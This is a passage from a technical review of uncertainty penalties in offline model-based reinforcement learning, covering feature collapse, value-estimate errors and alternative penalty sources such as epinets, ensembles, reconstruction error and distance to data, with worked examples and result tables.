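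Nikulin and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted the penalty's slopes for a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. When the random network received the state and action side by side, the slopes were noisy and pointed to the correct minimum only from nearby. They then used a technique called feature-wise linear modulation, in which the state controls how the network scales and shifts its internal values for the action. This made the slopes smooth, and the policy could minimize the penalty. On 18 standard datasets, the full method averaged 85.2, level with a leading ensemble method and above the 73.6 of a common method without an ensemble.

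The score distinguished the novel actions throughout, so this is not feature collapse. It is a measured example of the problem Suh and colleagues raised about local minima in ensemble disagreement. A fixed test measures the penalty's value at chosen points, but a policy in training also depends on the penalty's slope between them. A constraint that separates novel and familiar inputs in feature space doesn't guarantee that following the score's slope leads from the novel inputs to the familiar ones.

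### What the weight of the penalty reveals

Changing λ helps distinguish a penalty that is too weak from one that is flat. No λ can stop a policy from exploiting a direction in which the features don't change at all, so if a larger λ stops the exploitation, the penalty must have been rising in that direction.

Li and colleagues' experiments with the four-legged ANYmal D show the second pattern. With the weight λ set to 1, the imagined reward rose steadily during training, the ensemble disagreement stayed under control, and the robot walked well. Values of 0.5 and below were too low to work, and values of 2 and above made the robot too cautious.

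This rules out complete feature collapse as the cause of the failures at low λ, at least in the directions that mattered most. The features may still have nearly collapsed in some directions, because a larger λ can compensate when features shrink a difference without erasing it. The five prediction heads share one recurrent network, so none of them could respond to a difference that this network had erased. Li and colleagues did not look for such differences.

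The narrow range of useful weights also makes a single result hard to interpret. If Li and colleagues had tried only λ = 0.5, they might have concluded that uncertainty penalties don't work. The LOMPO policy that failed to pull the block also used λ = 0.5, but its score has different units, so the two weights can't be compared directly.

The robot succeeded with expert data, while the walker trained on images failed. Li and colleagues explain that their real-world recordings contain no falls or collisions, and that the penalty keeps the policy within this narrow range of good behaviour. For that to work, the penalty must rise outside the range, which the image-based walker's penalty did poorly. The robot's model received 45 sensor readings rather than images, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the encoder.

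### When the value estimate is at fault

A policy can also fail when the model is correct and the penalty is accurate. Most methods simulate only a few steps of an episode and use a value estimate for everything that follows. If that estimate is too high, the policy will steer towards the states where the simulation stops.

Rezaeifar and colleagues describe the underlying problem for agents that learn from recorded data without a world model. The training target includes the estimated value of the next action, which the policy chooses and may not appear in the data. Suppose the action's true value is 5 but the network estimates 50. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target becomes 50.5 instead of 5.95, and later updates pass the error on to earlier states.

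Subtracting the penalty from the rewards of recorded transitions has almost no effect, because the penalty is designed to be low for recorded actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract it from the value of the next action. If the penalty for that action is 45, the target returns to 5.95.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about world models in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose each simulated run starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps. Some states can be reached only on the fifth step. Training uses their estimated values as targets but never simulates what happens after them, so it never corrects those values. An overestimate can then spread backwards to all the states that lead there. They argue that this can happen even when the true dynamics replace the learned model.

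The model's error is then zero, so an accurate uncertainty penalty is zero too. Neither a better encoder nor a better estimate of the model's error would solve the problem. An inaccurate penalty might even help if it happened to be high for the states at the end of a run. So if a policy performs poorly, or improves when a penalty is added, that doesn't by itself show that the model was wrong.

Longer simulations should reduce this problem, since fewer states then lie just beyond their reach, but the evidence is mixed. In *Revisiting Design Choices*, an automatic search over settings often selected much longer simulations than usual. For one Hopper dataset, it chose 43 steps and a penalty weight of 39, and the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. But the search changed several settings at once, so the longer simulations may not explain the gain. For Lu and colleagues' image-based method, lengthening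 simulations from 5 steps to 15 lowered the average score by about 16%, and shortening them to 2 lowered it by about 6%. Longer simulations also give the model's errors more time to grow, which can offset the benefit.

A more informative test compares the rewards the model predicts along a run with the rewards the same policy earns in reality. A wrong value at the end of the run can lead the policy to choose bad actions, but it doesn't add to the predicted rewards along the way. If those are high and the real ones are low, the model has made an error. Li and colleagues found this pattern at low λ, and *Revisiting Design Choices* found it with its exploitative policies. Value errors may have contributed in both cases, but they can't be the whole explanation. The example of the car that reappeared in a safe place doesn't depend on a value estimate, because the wrong prediction is visible in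 the imagined images.

The published results don't establish why the image-based walker trained on expert data scored 4.8. Value errors, an uninformative penalty and information lost in the encoder could each have caused it.

### Isolating the effect of the encoder

None of these experiments changes only the encoder. To test whether a bi-Lipschitz constraint helps, one could train two policies with the same data, reward and type of uncertainty score, but constrain the encoder for only one of them. One could then replay the policies' chosen states in the true simulator, as in *Revisiting Design Choices*, and compare the true error at each state with the penalty.

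The policies would have to train with the penalty, since exploitation without it doesn't show whether a policy can find low-penalty directions. One would also have to measure the features directly. A random search over pixels, like the one by Smith and colleagues, can find collisions in an encoder, but only states from the policy's own runs show whether its actions can reach those collisions.

Each encoder would also need its own range of λ, because a constraint changes the scale of the features and therefore the size of any penalty based on feature distance. If spectral normalization halves all feature distances, a policy with λ = 1 has the same weighted penalty as an unconstrained one with λ = 0.5. On Li and colleagues' robot, switching between these two values of λ was enough to change whether the policy walked or failed.

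## Computing the penalty from other features

A designer who can't stop the encoder from merging two states can still compute the penalty from a different input. If the encoder merges a twisting tower with an upright one, the new penalty can separate them only if its input still contains the twist. That input might come from an earlier layer, a different network or the sensors directly.

The layers of a network run in sequence, so two inputs with the same values at one layer have the same values at every later layer. Inputs that differ at one layer can still have the same values at a later one. Computing the score from an earlier layer can therefore remove exact collisions but never add any. However, it also exposes the score to more irrelevant detail.

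### New layers on the same features

An epinet is a small network that adds uncertainty to the output of a larger one. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use one to train policies on fixed datasets. The larger network estimates the value μ(s,a) of an action and supplies features ψ(s), typically from its last hidden layer. The epinet σ combines these features with the action and a random vector z:

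Q(s,a,z) = μ(s,a) + σ(ψ(s), a, z)

Different draws of z give different value estimates, and their spread is the uncertainty. The method represents this spread with an ellipsoid and trains the policy on the worst values inside it. Part of σ has fixed random weights so that the estimates vary even where data are scarce.

If two states have the same ψ, they also have the same σ for any given action and z, including the part with fixed weights. When ψ is the last hidden layer, μ is also the same, so both states get the same ellipsoid. An unfamiliar action can still get a wide spread, but an unfamiliar state can't if the larger network has merged it with a familiar one.

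The shared features did no visible harm in Chenreddy and Delage's tests. With 1,000 recorded transitions of a simulated moon landing, the method scored 97, where a reference policy scores 100. A standard method that uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble scored 69. An ensemble with the same kind of ellipsoid also scored 97, so the improvement came from the ellipsoid, not the epinet. These policies trained against the uncertainty score, but nobody compared the features of the states they reached with those of recorded states.

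DDAR also adds a layer on top of the encoder. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) introduced it to avoid feature collapse without a Lipschitz constraint. The layer computes the cosine similarity between the features z and each of a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes. The uncertainty is the distance from the resulting vector of similarities to the nearest class centre.

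The paper proves that the new layer T satisfies

‖T(z₁) − T(z₂)‖ ≤ τ‖z₁ − z₂‖

for some positive τ, and on this basis calls the layer distance-preserving. But this is only an upper bound. If the encoder has merged two inputs, the right side is zero, so the bound guarantees that they stay merged. The layer also merges inputs that the encoder kept apart, because cosine similarity ignores length. The features (1, 1) and (10, 10), for example, have the same similarity to every prototype.

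DDAR could still reduce collapse indirectly, because the encoder trains with the prototypes and may learn to keep more information. After training on CIFAR-10, DDAR detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.947 for an ensemble of ten models. After training on CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.829, 0.821 and 0.832, respectively. But the encoder in these tests had 12 residual layers, and residual connections can reduce collapse on their own.

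### Separate encoders

An ensemble of heads on one encoder has the same limitation as an epinet. An ensemble whose members each have their own encoder can do better if the encoders don't all erase the same differences. Suppose each of five encoders has a 30% chance of erasing a given difference. All five erase it in about 0.2% of cases if the chances are independent, but in 30% of cases if the encoders always erase it together.

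Members that train on the same data with the same loss are likely to agree for a common reason. In the earlier linear example, x₂ was 0 in all the training data, and weight decay shrank its weight from 0.5 to about 0.003. Five members would start with five different weights, but weight decay would divide all of them by about 150. Their disagreement about the novel input (1, 10) would shrink by the same factor.

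The ensemble may detect the novel state even if every encoder merges it with a familiar one. One encoder might give the twisting tower the features of an upright tower, and another might give it those of a leaning tower, so the members' predictions would differ. If the predictions agree anyway, the ensemble fails to detect the state.

### An earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss leave a trained classifier unchanged and compute the uncertainty from one of its intermediate layers. To choose the layer, they first measure neural collapse by the ratio

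variance within classes / total variance

Suppose a layer has one feature and two equally common classes, centred at −1 and 1. If the variance within each class is 0.5, the ratio of within-class variance to total variance is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the variance within each class is 0.1, the ratio is 0.09. The method treats a layer as collapsed when this ratio is below 0.2. From the remaining layers, it selects the one where assigning each input to the nearest class centre is most often correct. It then compresses that layer's output and fits a probability distribution to the result.

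Using features from an earlier layer worked well for VGG-16, a network without residual connections. After the network was trained on handwritten digits, the density of its final features separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.93, while the density at the chosen earlier layer separated them perfectly. For a ResNet-18, the final layer, an earlier layer and spectral normalization all gave an AUROC of 0.99, so the test was too easy to show a difference.

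The selection rule can miss feature collapse because both measurements use only familiar classes. Differences in lighting alone could keep the ratio high in a layer that has already lost information about a tower's twist. The ratio doesn't count collisions between inputs. In a ResNet-50, the compression step raised it from 0.28 to 0.50, even though compression can merge inputs but never separate them. Compression may also discard a kind of change that never occurred in the data, as in the accelerator study.

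In a world model, imagined states exist only as predicted features, usually from the encoder's final layer, so there is no image to pass through the earlier layers. Fang and colleagues' patch features, which predicted failed episodes better than the planning features did, came from real images. To use such features when training on imagined states, the model would have to predict them too.

If it did, and the predicted reward came from a later layer, the policy would lose one way to exploit collapse. A change that has no effect on the penalty's layer has no effect on later layers either, so it can't raise the predicted reward. The policy could still drift or exploit a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar action.

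### Embeddings of a pretrained robot policy

A vision-language-action policy is a network pretrained on images and text, then trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) leave such a policy unchanged and fit a Gaussian process to the features, or embeddings, it computes for its training demonstrations. The Gaussian process's variance is close to 0 at the demonstrations and close to 1 far from all of them.

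The penalty was computed from several sets of features. A "context" score averages the features of each camera and of the instruction, appends eight numbers describing the robot's state, and compresses the resulting 2,888 numbers to 512. An "action" score uses the last hidden layer of the part of the policy that generates movements. The disagreement between two separately trained policies served as a comparison.

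On ten simulated household tasks, higher uncertainty went with lower success, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for the context score and 0.75 for the disagreement score. But counting the demonstrations for each task gave a stronger correlation, 0.82. This test therefore mostly measures whether a score identifies tasks with few or no demonstrations.

A second test altered parts of the starting observation. The table shows how well each score separated altered observations from unaltered ones. The single-input column gives the best of four scores, each computed from one camera, the instruction or the robot's state.

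| Alteration | Best single input | Context | Action | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gripper position off by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Target object rotated by 90° | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction names objects not in the scene | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

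The context score includes the gripper's position, yet it did no better than chance when that position was wrong. The position makes up only eight of the 2,888 numbers, which may be too few to affect the score much, or the compression may have removed it. Adding a second network didn't solve the problem either, since the two separately trained policies disagreed only slightly more than usual.

The last row shows a weakness of scoring each input separately. The instruction and the scene were both familiar, and only their combination was new, so the scores for single inputs missed it.

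Keller and colleagues also compared how well the scores detected each alteration with how much that alteration reduced success. Across the alterations, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.75 and 0.79 for the context, action and two-policy scores. But some changes to the scene that the action score detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 percentage points, while some that it detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20.

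None of the experiments optimized a policy against a score. They used the scores to request new demonstrations and to hand difficult cases to a stronger policy. After 75 requests guided by the context score, the robot succeeded in 65.7% of attempts, compared with 54.7% after random requests. In both cases, the procedure acts on high scores, but a policy exploits the penalty where scores are wrongly low. If a new situation has nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, its score will be low, and the procedure will rarely request a demonstration of it.

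### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs should reconstruct novel ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a penalty. Feature collapse can even help if the error is measured between the original image and the reconstruction. If the encoder gives the twisting tower the features of an upright one, the decoder draws an upright tower, and the difference between the two images reveals the collapse. But a harmless change of background can produce an even larger error, and an imagined state has no original image to compare with.

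Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, reconstruct features instead. Their world model predicts future features of DINOv2, the pretrained image network mentioned earlier, and an autoencoder reconstructs each prediction. A planner then looks for actions that minimize

distance from the final features to the goal's features + w × sum of reconstruction errors

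The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the ones with the best scores and samples new sequences around them, so it optimizes against the score. Jing and Boularias tested it on a simulated arm that had to arrange loose particles, a rope or a cloth. The table shows how far the result was from the goal, averaged over five scenes.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
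|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The penalty improved 11 of the 12 results, but five scenes is a small sample, and the cloth results fluctuate as the weight rises. Jing and Boularias also use the best weight for each task in their main comparison, which makes the improvement look larger. They report that the predicted images looked closer to reality with the penalty, but they didn't measure whether the score was high where the predictions were wrong.

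The score depends only on the predicted features. If the model wrongly predicts familiar features after an unfamiliar action, as it did for the car that reappeared in a safe place, the autoencoder reconstructs them well and the penalty stays low. The reconstruction error also need not grow with distance from the training data. For example, a linear autoencoder trained on points with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ = 0 can reconstruct (1000, 0) perfectly.

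Reconstruction can instead be part of the encoder's training, but this did not prevent collapse in the experiments of Charpentier and colleagues described earlier. The reconstruction term improved results slightly on handwritten digits and not at all on CIFAR-100, possibly because training measures the error only on familiar inputs. If x₂ is always 0 in the data, the decoder can output 0 without receiving any information about x₂. It would then reconstruct the novel input (1, 10) as (1, 0). The training term doesn't prevent this collapse, but a score that compares input and output would detect it, since the squared error is 100.

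### Distance to the data itself

A penalty can also skip the encoder and measure distance between the original states and actions. Two different inputs are then never at distance zero, so exact feature collapse can't occur. Suh and colleagues use a smoothed version of half the squared distance to the nearest data point:

d²(x) = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + C

Here the xᵢ are the data points, σ controls the smoothing, and C is a constant that keeps the result positive. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent on this penalty provably leads to a data point from almost every starting point as σ shrinks to zero.

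At any minimum of the penalty, x is a weighted average of the data points that gives nearer points more weight. If the data points are −1 and 1, then x = tanh(x/σ²). With σ = 1, the only solution is x = 0, halfway between the points, where there are no data. With σ = 0.5, the minima are at about −0.999 and 0.999. The theorem applies only to the penalty, so a planner that also maximizes reward can still settle some distance from the data.

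The paper gives two versions of the earlier error bound for the smoothed distance. The main text multiplies this distance by √(2L), but the proof multiplies it by √2·L, where L is again the largest change in error per unit of distance. For the robot whose foot lands two centimetres from a safe foothold, L was at least 50 per metre. With L at 50 and no smoothing, the proof's version, which is correct, adds an error of 1, while the main text's adds only about 0.14. A penalty based on the main text's formula would therefore be about seven times too small.

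Ensemble variance has no comparable guarantee. Suh and colleagues tested both penalties on a cart that must swing a pole upright, using data that covered only a limited range of states. Without a penalty, the planned motion left that range and failed in the true simulation. With the distance penalty, the plan stayed inside the range and succeeded. When the penalty was the variance of an ensemble of six networks, a gradient-based planner did worse than one that sampled random plans. They suspect that the gradient-based planner got stuck in local minima of the variance, which random sampling can sometimes escape. The result fits that explanation, but they didn't locate the minima.

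In another test, a planner moved a dot across a 32-by-32-pixel image by choosing a whole image as the control signal at each of 15 steps.

| Method | Planned cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.80 | 1,862 |
| Distance to data | 88 | 125 |
| Ensemble of ten, gradient-based | 4,032 | 1,380 |

Without a penalty, the planner exploited the model by imagining unrealistic images. With the ensemble, it couldn't even find a good imagined plan.

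These pictures contained little except the dot, and the 200,000 training examples covered its whole range of positions. A camera image of a workshop is harder, as the earlier example of the cloud and the slipped block suggests. If the cloud darkens all 12,288 values of a colour image by 0.05, the image moves 5.5 units in pixel distance. If the block changes 24 values by 0.5, the image moves only 2.4 units, so the harmless change gets the larger penalty. Pixel distance also stops growing once a block on a plain floor has moved by more than its own width, and the penalty then no longer gives the policy a reason to bring the block back.

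Comparing every state with the whole dataset is also slow, so Suh and colleagues train a network to estimate the gradient of the distance. With this estimate, the exact guarantee no longer applies. Their method scored higher than Yu and colleagues' method on seven of nine standard robot datasets, which contain joint readings instead of images.

### Which differences reach the penalty

The options differ in where they can discard input differences that raise the true error. The last column shows whether a policy or planner could optimize against the score in this section's studies.

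| Source of the penalty | The difference doesn't reach the penalty if | Optimized against? |
|---|---|---|
| Epinet on shared features | The shared encoder erases it | Yes |
| DDAR | The encoder erases it, or it changes only the length of the feature vector | No |
| Ensemble with separate encoders | The members' predictions still agree | Yes |
| Earlier layer | That layer or the compression erases it | No |
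| Embeddings of a pretrained policy | The policy, the averaging or the compression erases it | No |
| Reconstruction of predicted features | The pretrained encoder or the predictor erases it, or the autoencoder reproduces it | Yes |
| Distance between original inputs | The sensors don't record it, or larger harmless differences hide it | Yes |

A designer could combine several scores and use the highest, so that a difference has to raise only one of them. But this would increase false alarms. If five scores each flag 5% of familiar states independently, together they flag about 23%. Training would also push the policy toward states with high predicted reward where all five scores are low.
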